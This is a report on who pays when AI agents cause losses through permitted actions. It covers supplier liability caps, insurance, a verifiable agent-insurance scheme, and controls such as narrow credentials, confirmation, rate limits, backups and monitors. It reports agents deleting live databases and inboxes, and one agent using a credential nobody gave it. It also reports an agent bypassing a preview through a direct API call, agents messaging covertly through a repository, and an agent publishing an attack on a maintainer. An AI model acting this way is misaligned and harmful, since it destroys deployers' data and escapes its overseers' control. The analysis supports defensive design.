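Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month for a coding agent and $1,500 a month for cloud hosting, on terms like Anysphere's and Railway's. The agent deletes the company's database. The company spends $50,000 rebuilding the data, refunds customers $70,000, and loses $280,000 in profits, for a total loss of $400,000.

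The caps are $24,000 for the agent maker and $18,000 for the host. The company could therefore recover at most $42,000, or 10.5% of its loss, and legal fees could use up much of that. Anysphere's ordinary *Terms of Service* for Cursor cap liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100, which would reduce the agent maker's share to $12,000. Under those terms, a single developer paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

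A cap only limits how much a supplier can owe, and the exclusions apply first. Both contracts exclude lost profits and lost data, and the suppliers would probably call the refunds an indirect loss. On a strict reading, the suppliers owe the company nothing.

If the company proved that the host was grossly negligent, meaning careless far beyond an ordinary mistake, the host's exclusions and cap would no longer apply, and the company could claim the full $400,000. An API that deletes data immediately, with no undo, might not be enough to prove this if the documentation warned customers about it. If the agent maker was grossly negligent, it would lose its cap but keep its exclusions.

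In this example, the company gets the model through the agent maker, so it has no contract with the model developer. The agent maker does have one, and if it compensates the company, it could try to recover the money from the developer. A large agent maker may pay far more than $400,000 a year for models, in which case the twelve-month cap would hardly matter, but the exclusion of indirect losses would still matter.

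### Insurance for a permitted action

Three common types of business insurance might respond, and each fits such a loss badly.

| Policy | What it typically covers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The policyholder's own costs, and some claims by others, after a security failure | Nobody broke in |
| Professional liability | Clients' claims that the policyholder did its work negligently | It does not pay for the policyholder's own lost data |
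| General liability | Outsiders' claims for injury, property damage or defamation | Standard US forms do not count electronic data as tangible property |

Cyber insurance comes closest to covering such harm, but many of its provisions depend on unauthorised access. The payroll firm would have a weaker argument for this than PocketOS, because it had given its agent the account the agent used, whereas nobody had given PocketOS's agent the domain token for its task. PocketOS would then be telling its insurer that the access was unauthorised, while Railway maintained that the request was properly authenticated. Both statements could be true, so the claim would depend on how the policy defines authority.

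Some cyber policies also cover "system failure", an unplanned outage that can result from an employee's mistake. This cover suits permitted actions much better, although insurers often set a lower limit for it and pay only after a waiting period of several hours. It would not help Yue, because her mail service kept running while her emails disappeared. It might not cover the shop that refunded $14,700 by mistake either, because no system stopped working.

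If the company with the $400,000 loss has system-failure cover of up to $250,000 with a $25,000 deductible, and the insurer accepts the whole claim, the company receives $250,000. That is about six times the two suppliers' caps combined. The insurer can usually pursue the suppliers in the company's place, but the same caps limit what it can recover and so, in the long run, affect the premiums it has to charge.

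### New exclusions and new policies

Most older policies do not mention AI, so policyholders can argue that these policies cover losses involving it. Insurers have begun writing exclusions to prevent this. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, released optional exclusions for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and defamation claims arising from generative AI, while a narrower one excludes only defamation and similar claims. Verisk's exclusions change little for a deployer whose agent deletes the deployer's own database, because general liability insurance would not have covered that loss anyway, but they matter more if the agent defames someone.

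The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

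Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system first, and a single wrong answer is not enough for a payout. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 tasks both in testing and in use, it has performed as expected. Such a policy could therefore fail to cover the rare, severe mistake that a deployer fears most. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard, AIUC-1, and independent audits against that standard.

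### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues propose to avoid arguments over policy wording by having a program decide each claim. Their example is an email assistant whose maker promises that it will write only to people on an approved list. A claim would go through five steps:

1. The agent maker registers the promise on a public blockchain, a shared record that nobody can quietly change. It sets a fixed payout, such as 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency), and deposits a reserve, such as 1 ether.
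2. While the agent works, software records each tool call, its result and any permission the user gave. Before each call, it also sends the user a signed note of what the agent is about to do, so the maker cannot run a call and leave it out.
3. A user who finds an email to somebody off the list files a claim and puts down a bond, which discourages baseless claims.
4. The maker has three days to give the records to an independent verifier. The verifier checks them against digital fingerprints stored during the session, which reveal any later alteration, and runs the promised test.
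5. If the test finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the bond goes to the maker. If the maker's records are missing or altered, the user wins.

The verdict is $\phi(T;\theta)$, where $\phi$ is the test, $T$ is the record of the session and $\theta$ holds the settings (here the approved list). The same record and settings always produce the same verdict. Recording a session costs less than a cent.

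Because of the fifth step, the maker gains nothing by losing its records. But users normally have only thirty days after a session to file, which may be too short for losses that surface later. The scheme works more like a deposit that the maker forfeits than like ordinary insurance, because it does not pool the risks of many policyholders. The payout is the same whether the user lost one file or $400,000.

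### Incidents the scheme would catch or miss

Hua and colleagues apply their promises to nine real incidents. Six of them show where the limits are.

| Incident | Promise | Would a violation show? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | No destructive action without permission | Yes, if Replit had declared the database tool destructive |
| Yue's inbox | No destructive action without permission | Yes, if the agent used a dedicated tool for deleting email |
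| Home folder deleted by an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol | No destructive action without permission | Only that nobody had approved the command |
| Lobstar Wilde transfer | A limit on each payment | Yes, if the record includes the amount |
| OpenAI agents exchanging messages through a software repository | Repository for reading only | Yes, if the records identify each write |
| Agent's published attack on a software maintainer | None | No, because judging defamation requires interpretation |

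In the home-folder case, a helper agent got the folder's location wrong and ran a shell command that deleted its user's files. A promise can require approval for that exact command, but the verifier cannot tell from the command alone which files it removed. If the user had approved the command, or had given the agent standing permission to run shell commands, the test would find no violation. The same applies to Yue's inbox if the agent deleted her emails through the shell. The DataTalks.Club deletion would also pass the test, because Grigorev let the command run.

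The PocketOS deletion was also a shell command. A maker could give the agent a separate deletion tool that records what it deletes, instead of promising to have users approve every shell command, which they might soon do out of habit. The tool helps only if the agent can't get around it with curl.

Lobstar Wilde and Yue's agent both ran on OpenClaw, free software that people operate themselves, so it is unclear which company would have put up the deposit.

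The scheme detected 63.6% of violations overall, but most of those it caught were planted attacks, so that rate is a weaker guide to incidents without an attacker. In ordinary customer-service tasks, it caught 49 of the 274 runs with a violation (18%), or 164 (60%) with the structured records that Hua and colleagues added. False alarms can also make the maker pay when the agent did as it was told. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and supplied her address. The program flagged a violation because the address was not on the approved list.

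### Moral hazard

Insurance can make people less careful, since somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. A deployer with full cover has less reason to keep a second backup or limit an agent's credentials. Insurers usually respond with a deductible, and they can make backups a condition of the policy. But conditions can defeat the purpose of insurance. If a policy requires a person to read every prompt before approving it, the insurer may be able to refuse most of deployers' claims.

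Liability caps have a similar effect on suppliers. A host that owes at most a year's fees has little legal reason to spend money on an undo window, even when that is by far the cheapest way to prevent the loss. Concern for its reputation can still lead a host to make such changes. This was probably why Railway changed its API after the PocketOS incident, as no court order or payout was reported.

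The fixed payouts in verifiable agent insurance also give users a reason to trick an agent into breaking a promise, since they can then collect the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever the user tries. They also point out that an agent's maker who knows how to trigger a violation could claim the money in its own reserve before real victims do. Anyone could see that the reserve was empty, but the victims would still not be paid.

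### Pricing without failure rates

An insurer needs to know roughly how often a loss happens and how large it is. Incident catalogues don't show how often, and a clean test record narrows the range less than it might seem. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 test sessions without destroying a database. By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. For a deployer that runs 10,000 sessions a year and would lose $400,000 each time, the highest plausible expected loss is

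$$10{,}000 \times \frac{3}{100{,}000} \times \$400{,}000 = \$120{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

The real figure could also be close to zero. A premium of $5,000 might be far too low or far too high, and the test results would not show which.

Insurers can still sell cover despite this uncertainty. They can set low limits, charge a large margin and change the price every year, as they did when cyber insurance was new. But a price based on last year's claims may be wrong once the agent maker switches to a new model. Many agents also depend on the same few models, so one update could make thousands of them delete the wrong files in the same week. In that case, insuring more customers would increase the insurer's risk instead of spreading it. The reserve in the email example would cover ten payouts, and later claimants would have to wait for the maker to add money.

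Hua and colleagues leave open how large payouts and reserves should be. Better figures may have to come from insurers. An insurer that requires policyholders to report their losses and the number of sessions they run could calculate a failure rate.

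## Controls for actions an agent is allowed to take

An insurer can ask whether a customer keeps backups where the agent can't delete them, even if it doesn't know how often agents destroy data. Like such backups, several other controls work without detecting an attacker or predicting what a model will do. The table lists these controls in the order they take effect.

| Control | Harm it blocks | Who can install it | Main cost |
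|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Use of a permission the task didn't need | Service provider builds them, deployer chooses them | Set-up time, and tasks that stop for lack of access |
| Separate production account | Action on the wrong system | Deployer | A second environment with realistic data |
| Preview | Approval of an action whose effect nobody has seen | Service provider or agent maker | Development work and a short delay |
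| Confirmation by consequence | A single severe action | Agent maker or service provider | People's time and attention |
| Caps, rate limits and monitors with memory | Small actions that add up | Service provider or deployer | Legitimate work that stops on unusual days |
| Delayed deletion | Deletions that somebody notices in time | Service provider | Storage |
| Independent backup | Loss of the main copy, whatever the cause | Deployer | Storage and upkeep |
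| Rehearsed recovery | A backup that fails or takes too long to restore | Deployer | Staff time |

### Before the agent acts

A narrow credential gives an agent only the access its task needs, and a short-lived one expires after a set time, such as an hour, or when the session ends. IMDA recommends both for agents. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

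That ceiling is often too high. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers who used it, which would satisfy the rule, yet it could still delete a live environment. Sharing agents makes the problem worse. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance and report that agents usually run with their creator's access. One, who works in health care, explained that someone without access to patient records can get it by using a colleague's agent.

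Expiry mainly protects against misuse of credentials that people leave stored after using them. If Crane's domain token had expired an hour after he used it, it would not have worked when the PocketOS agent found it. Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes during the task itself, since deleting the volume took nine seconds. With the Railway connection that Abdelwahab recommends for agents, the customer also chooses in a browser which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and no token stays on the customer's disk.

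A deployer can choose only among the scopes the service provider has built. It also has to accept some interruptions, because an agent with narrow access will sometimes lack a permission it needs. If getting that permission takes an afternoon, people will issue a broad credential instead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get access only when it needs it and lose it when the task ends.

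If the production system runs in a separate account, the agent can't use the live system's credentials. Wang and colleagues recommend this separation because acting on the wrong target was the most common cause of real harm in their catalogue. If an agent in a test account confuses two databases, the worst result is lost test data. The deployer has to pay for the second environment and fill it with realistic data. Copying customers' records into it would create a privacy risk, so the deployer may have to invent records.

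The separation can also be less complete than it looks. On Railway, an administrator can restrict an environment so that other members can't see its settings or logs, but those members can still deploy to it by pushing code. An agent with the same rights could write a database change that works in testing but deletes a live table once deployed. Separation also doesn't help with jobs like issuing refunds, which have to happen on the live system.

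Isolating agents, where possible, can save people work. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lets its developers run coding agents in sandboxes where the agents need to ask for approval less often.

### At the moment of action

A preview shows what an action will do before it happens. Railway can collect a project's pending changes and display them as a list of differences. The changes take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard individual changes.

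A preview is only as accurate as the information behind it. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complex shell commands and their side effects in plain language, which helps people who can't read the commands. But if the agent writes the explanation, it will repeat the agent's misunderstandings. The PocketOS agent, for example, would presumably have said, wrongly, that it was deleting a staging volume.

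A service provider can avoid this weakness by generating the preview from the current state of the system. That takes development work, and it covers only actions that go through the preview. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's list of changes by calling the API directly.

An agent that seeks confirmation needs a rule for when to ask. CodeBuddy's rule is based mostly on the type of tool. It reads files freely but asks before editing them or running a shell command. An approval for a shell command can last for the whole project, unless the software flags a later command as suspicious. But the same command can do something quite different a month later. A rule based on consequences would instead require confirmation when an action is irreversible, costs more than a set amount or affects people outside the firm.

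| Action | Rule on the command's name | Rule on the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary file | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| Delete a folder that has no other copy | Asks | Asks |
| Delete a live volume through an ordinary web request | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Run tests that empty a live table | Doesn't ask | Asks |

In the payroll example, a consequence rule could have replaced 47 prompts with one. The software would have had to check whether another copy of "old_exports" existed, which takes time on a large disk.

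No single party has all the information such a rule needs. The service provider knows which of its operations it can undo, the deployer knows which data matters, and the agent maker controls when the agent can stop and ask. A provider could label each operation as reversible or not, and the agent maker could have the agent ask for confirmation before the irreversible ones. Shell commands on the user's own machine have no provider, so the agent maker would have to work out their consequences itself. When it can't, having the agent ask is safer, but each uncertain case adds another prompt.

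Dayos, a business-software company described in IMDA's framework, sorts its IT support tickets by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

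Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and a reviewer checks a sample of them every two weeks. Calling them fully reversible seems optimistic, because if the agent gives a new password to the wrong person, resetting it again is easy but doesn't undo what that person has already read. A consequence rule therefore has to cover what an action makes possible as well as the action itself.

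The people supervising an agent also have to be available and paying attention. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable, so an agent working overnight may sit idle until morning. It also suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate proves little by itself, so a company could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many people reject it.

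A strict consequence rule would trigger constantly for some agents. Everything a support agent does affects a customer, and most refunds are hard to get back. A shop therefore has to set a threshold, but the 300 mistaken refunds, at $49 each, all fell below a $50 threshold.

### Across many actions

A rate limit restricts how many actions of one kind an agent can take in a given period. With a limit of 20 deletions an hour, Summer Yue would probably have lost about 20 emails before she reached her computer, instead of more than 200. But an agent asked to delete 1,000 old emails would need about 50 hours under the same limit. Rate limits also don't prevent a single disastrous action like the PocketOS deletion.

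A spending cap limits the total amount an agent can spend instead of the number of actions it can take. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses one for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may use and sets a ceiling on the combined bank transfer. The ceiling is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. If salaries totaled $80,000 and the margin was 5%, the ceiling would be $84,000. That would stop an overpayment caused by a misplaced decimal point, but the ceiling alone would not stop the agent from paying one person's $4,000 to somebody else.

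A cap set in money also requires a reliable price for the asset the agent is sending. Lobstar Wilde sent tokens whose value nobody could state exactly, so a daily limit on the share of the wallet it could send might have worked better than a dollar limit.

A monitor with memory can compare an agent's recent actions with what is normal. Suppose the shop with the $49 refunds usually loses three parcels a day. The monitor could pause the agent after the tenth refund, when the shop had paid $490, and ask a person whether so many parcels are missing. Unlike a fixed limit, this check allows for different responses to a tracking error and a real loss. If a failure in the tracking system had made 300 parcels look lost, the pause would save the other $14,210. If a lorry had burned with 300 parcels on board, the person could approve the remaining 290 refunds all at once.

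The count has to cover everything the deployer's agents do. If the shop runs five agents, each with its own daily limit of $1,000, together they can pay out $5,000 a day. The payment service is well placed to keep a joint count because all the refunds pass through it, but it needs a record of which agents belong to the same shop. IMDA's advice to issue and track all of an organisation's agent identities centrally would help provide that record.

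Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that would immediately cancel an agent's credentials, and those of any agents working for it, when a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. But stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If it loses access after deleting an environment and before recreating it, the customer is left without one. A circuit breaker is safest when the work has points at which it can stop without harm.

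### After a mistake

Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it later. It often needs little extra storage. If a company deletes 1% of its data each day, a two-day delay adds about 2% to what it stores.

The delay has to be longer than the time people take to notice the loss. Crane noticed within minutes, but if the payroll agent deleted "old_exports" on a Monday and nobody opened it until Friday, a 48-hour delay would already have ended. Data that people use once a month needs a delay of more than a month, or a separate backup.

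In the payroll case, the hidden folder would still take up space. After the deletion, the agent would find that it had not freed 40 gigabytes, and it might empty the recycle bin to finish the job. The firm could avoid this by moving hidden files to cheaper storage and giving the agent no permission to erase them there.

An independent backup protects against more kinds of loss, including deletions that people discover late. It must be stored in an account that the agent's credentials can't access, or one mistake can destroy both copies. PocketOS's ordinary backups lacked this separation and became unavailable together with the volume. The deployer can make an independent backup without changing the agent or the cloud host, so it is one of the few strong controls that don't depend on a supplier.

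The age of the backup determines how much data the deployer loses. With daily backups, a deletion at a random time destroys 12 hours of data on average and 24 at most. More frequent backups reduce the loss but cost more. The deployer must also keep older versions, because the newest backup may already contain the agent's mistake.

Rehearsing a recovery means restoring the backup into an empty environment, checking that the programs work with it and recording how long this takes. The Swedish television producers had a backup, but it failed when they needed it. Railway had PocketOS's data all along but still couldn't say after 30 hours whether recovery was possible. A rehearsal could have revealed either problem earlier, and would take perhaps a day's work every few months. It should include finding the credentials and reaching the supplier's support staff, since an outage can block both.

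None of these controls can recall an email or a payment, so a deployer could hold messages and payments for a few minutes before they go out.

### How defences performed in ROGUE-AI

Wang and colleagues ran about half of their replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. The table gives the number of sessions with harm out of all finished sessions.

| Model | Instructions or labels for the model | Tool-layer checks | Confirmation by a simulated user | Data-flow tracking |
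|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 of 39 | 3 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3 of 42 | 6 of 154 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 39 | 7 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 of 39 | 5 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 of 39 | 5 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |

Tool-layer checks, such as narrow credentials, spending caps and lists of allowed actions, kept harm at or below 5% for every model. Instructions worked about as well for three of the models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still caused harm in more than a quarter of their sessions. IMDA likewise prefers limits in the software to limits in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget", as Yue's agent did. Checks on an action's form were generally weaker than checks on its effect.

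The defences ran on different sets of replications, so their results in the table are not directly comparable. The 27 sessions for confirmation were probably nine situations that each model faced three times. No harm occurred in those sessions, which is encouraging, but nine situations are too few to show that confirmation is better than a tool-layer check that allowed harm in 3 of 144 sessions.

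Data-flow tracking also prevents only some kinds of harm. It records where information came from and restricts where the agent may send it. It could stop an agent from sending a private document to an address the agent found on a web page. It would probably have done little to protect the payroll folder, because the agent deleted the data without sending it anywhere.

The result for confirmation depends on an unusually good approver. The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and it never got tired or faced a deadline. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, if an agent attempted something harmful in 20 of 100 sessions, approvers would stop it in about three of those 20.

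Even an attentive person may be unable to apply the simulated user's rule. The payroll employee had asked for more disk space, so deleting a large old folder looked like part of the task. In the Replit replication, the dangerous step was running the tests, which hardly anyone would refuse unless they knew the tests used live data. A real user would need a preview, or a warning that specifies the hazard and its consequence. Such warnings reduced harm when Wang and colleagues gave them to the agents themselves.

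Requiring user confirmation may also prevent useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. Wang and colleagues think the agent probably waited at the prompt or the user refused a step the task needed. With data-flow tracking, it completed 18 of 27 (67%).

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with confirmation |
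|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it. Confirmation probably didn't make them more capable. More likely, the tasks with confirmation were easier, since these figures also combine different replications. If so, the drop for GPT-5.6-luna may understate how much confirmation hurt that model's performance. The experiment didn't measure how much of people's time confirmation would take, because its users were simulated.

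### Delegating work that somebody can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose building such controls into the way people and agents delegate tasks. One of their two main rules, "contract-first decomposition", is that nobody delegates a task unless there is a precise way to verify the result. If a task is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the person or agent delegating it splits it into smaller tasks until each can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test.

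Their other rule narrows authority at each handover. If $P_0$ is the set of permissions the user has, $P_1$ the set the first agent receives and $P_2$ the set that agent gives to a helper, then

$$P_0 \supset P_1 \supset P_2$$

Each set of permissions should contain only what the next task needs. In one case, a helper agent deleted a user's home folder when it got a location wrong. If the agent's access had been limited to one project folder, its delete command would have failed. The rule is less useful when an agent finds a credential that nobody gave it, as happened at PocketOS.

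Applied to the payroll firm, the two rules might produce these steps:

1. List folders that no program has opened for six months, with permission only to read.
2. For each one, verify that a second copy exists, again with permission only to read.
3. Move the folders that pass to a holding area, with write access to those folders only.
4. Delete them after the next payday, if nobody has objected.

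The payroll folder would fail at step 2 and stay where it was. But the plan works because somebody thought of step 2, which the first rule would not have required, since a script could already verify that the agent had freed 40 gigabytes.

Tomašev and colleagues also let tasks skip the whole procedure if they are short, predictable and unimportant, because the checks would take more effort than the task justifies. This is sensible, but clearing a disk can look like such a task even when it would delete the payroll.

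Open-ended work is even harder to check. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why customers are leaving and to do something about it. The agent can split off some parts with clear checks, such as counting cancellations by month, but no automated test can show whether it has found the real reason or responded well. Splitting the question further doesn't remove this problem, because choosing the parts is itself a judgement, and every part could pass its check while the combined answer was wrong.

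Tomašev and colleagues accept that open-ended research is hard to verify, and say it needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Taken literally, their first rule would forbid delegating much of this work. It may be more practical to check how the agent affected its surroundings and have a person judge the quality of its answer. The company could let the agent study a copy of the customer records and draft messages, but not give it permission to change the records or send anything. If the agent then formed a bad theory about cancellations, it would waste some time but could not harass any customers.

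Narrow authority also has a drawback when an agent is working on an open-ended question, because nobody can say in advance which records it will need. Such an agent tends to get broad permission to read, which increases the risk of disclosure if it can also contact outsiders. Splitting the job between one agent that reads and another that sends would reduce the risk, provided somebody reviews what passes between them.

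When work passes through a long chain of agents, Tomašev and colleagues would hold each agent accountable for all the work it accepted, including the parts it passed on. At set points in the chain, an agent would either assume liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the user to renew its authority. A company behind the agent would have to bear that liability, and few suppliers would accept this under their present terms. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding people to a chain only to absorb the blame, which would make them a moral crumple zone. Their proposal is a design without experiments, so it is unclear how often agents could find suitable checks in ordinary work.

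### What official frameworks ask for

Singapore's framework covers most of the controls described so far. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced the first version in January as guidance for organisations. The current version, from May, recommends narrow and temporary permissions, human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and continuous monitoring after deployment. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the framework, although a court might consider it when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

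In the United States, NIST's work is at an earlier stage and has a narrower focus. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the institute launched the initiative on 17 February with one consultation on agents' security and another on their identity and authorisation. The law firm Pillsbury says the identity project explores how companies can authenticate agents and define and enforce their permissions. It may lead to a demonstration using existing standards. None of this is binding, but Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and buyers' requirements for suppliers.

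Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which most coding agents and email assistants are not. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 14 would not have required a way to stop Yue's agent, although that was the control she most needed.

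The three differ on who must watch over an agent. IMDA wants every agent's identity to be traceable to an accountable party, which can be a human user, a department or even a supervising agent. It separately recommends giving users a human contact in case the agent malfunctions. An identity standard from NIST could make it easier to record whom an agent acts for, but that is different from requiring a company to appoint an owner. The EU AI Act goes furthest by requiring deployers of high-risk systems, under Article 26, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

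Companies seem to want clear ownership as well. Almost all the people Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted an inventory of agents and their owners. Some feared agents that would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. In an accompanying survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and so benefits if customers see these needs as urgent.

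Listing an agent's owner in an inventory prevents little harm unless the owner receives the monitor's alerts and can cancel the agent's credentials. Somebody also has to take over when the owner is on holiday or leaves the company. A department makes a poor owner, because everyone in it may assume that a colleague is watching.

IMDA comes closest to addressing harm that accumulates. It warns that one error can grow over later steps, as when an invented stock figure causes a series of wrong orders. It recommends rate limits, alerts when an agent repeats a tool call too often, and software that looks for unusual patterns. But the actions it lists as needing human approval are mostly single ones, such as a payment above a set amount. Article 14 doesn't mention small harms that add up, though an overseer who can notice anomalies might catch some of them. The usual permissions, which NIST's project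 aims to standardise, don't depend on what an agent has already done.

The shop with the refund agent could therefore follow IMDA's advice on approvals and still lose $14,700. Following the advice on monitoring would prevent that loss only if the alert were set to go off after few enough refunds.
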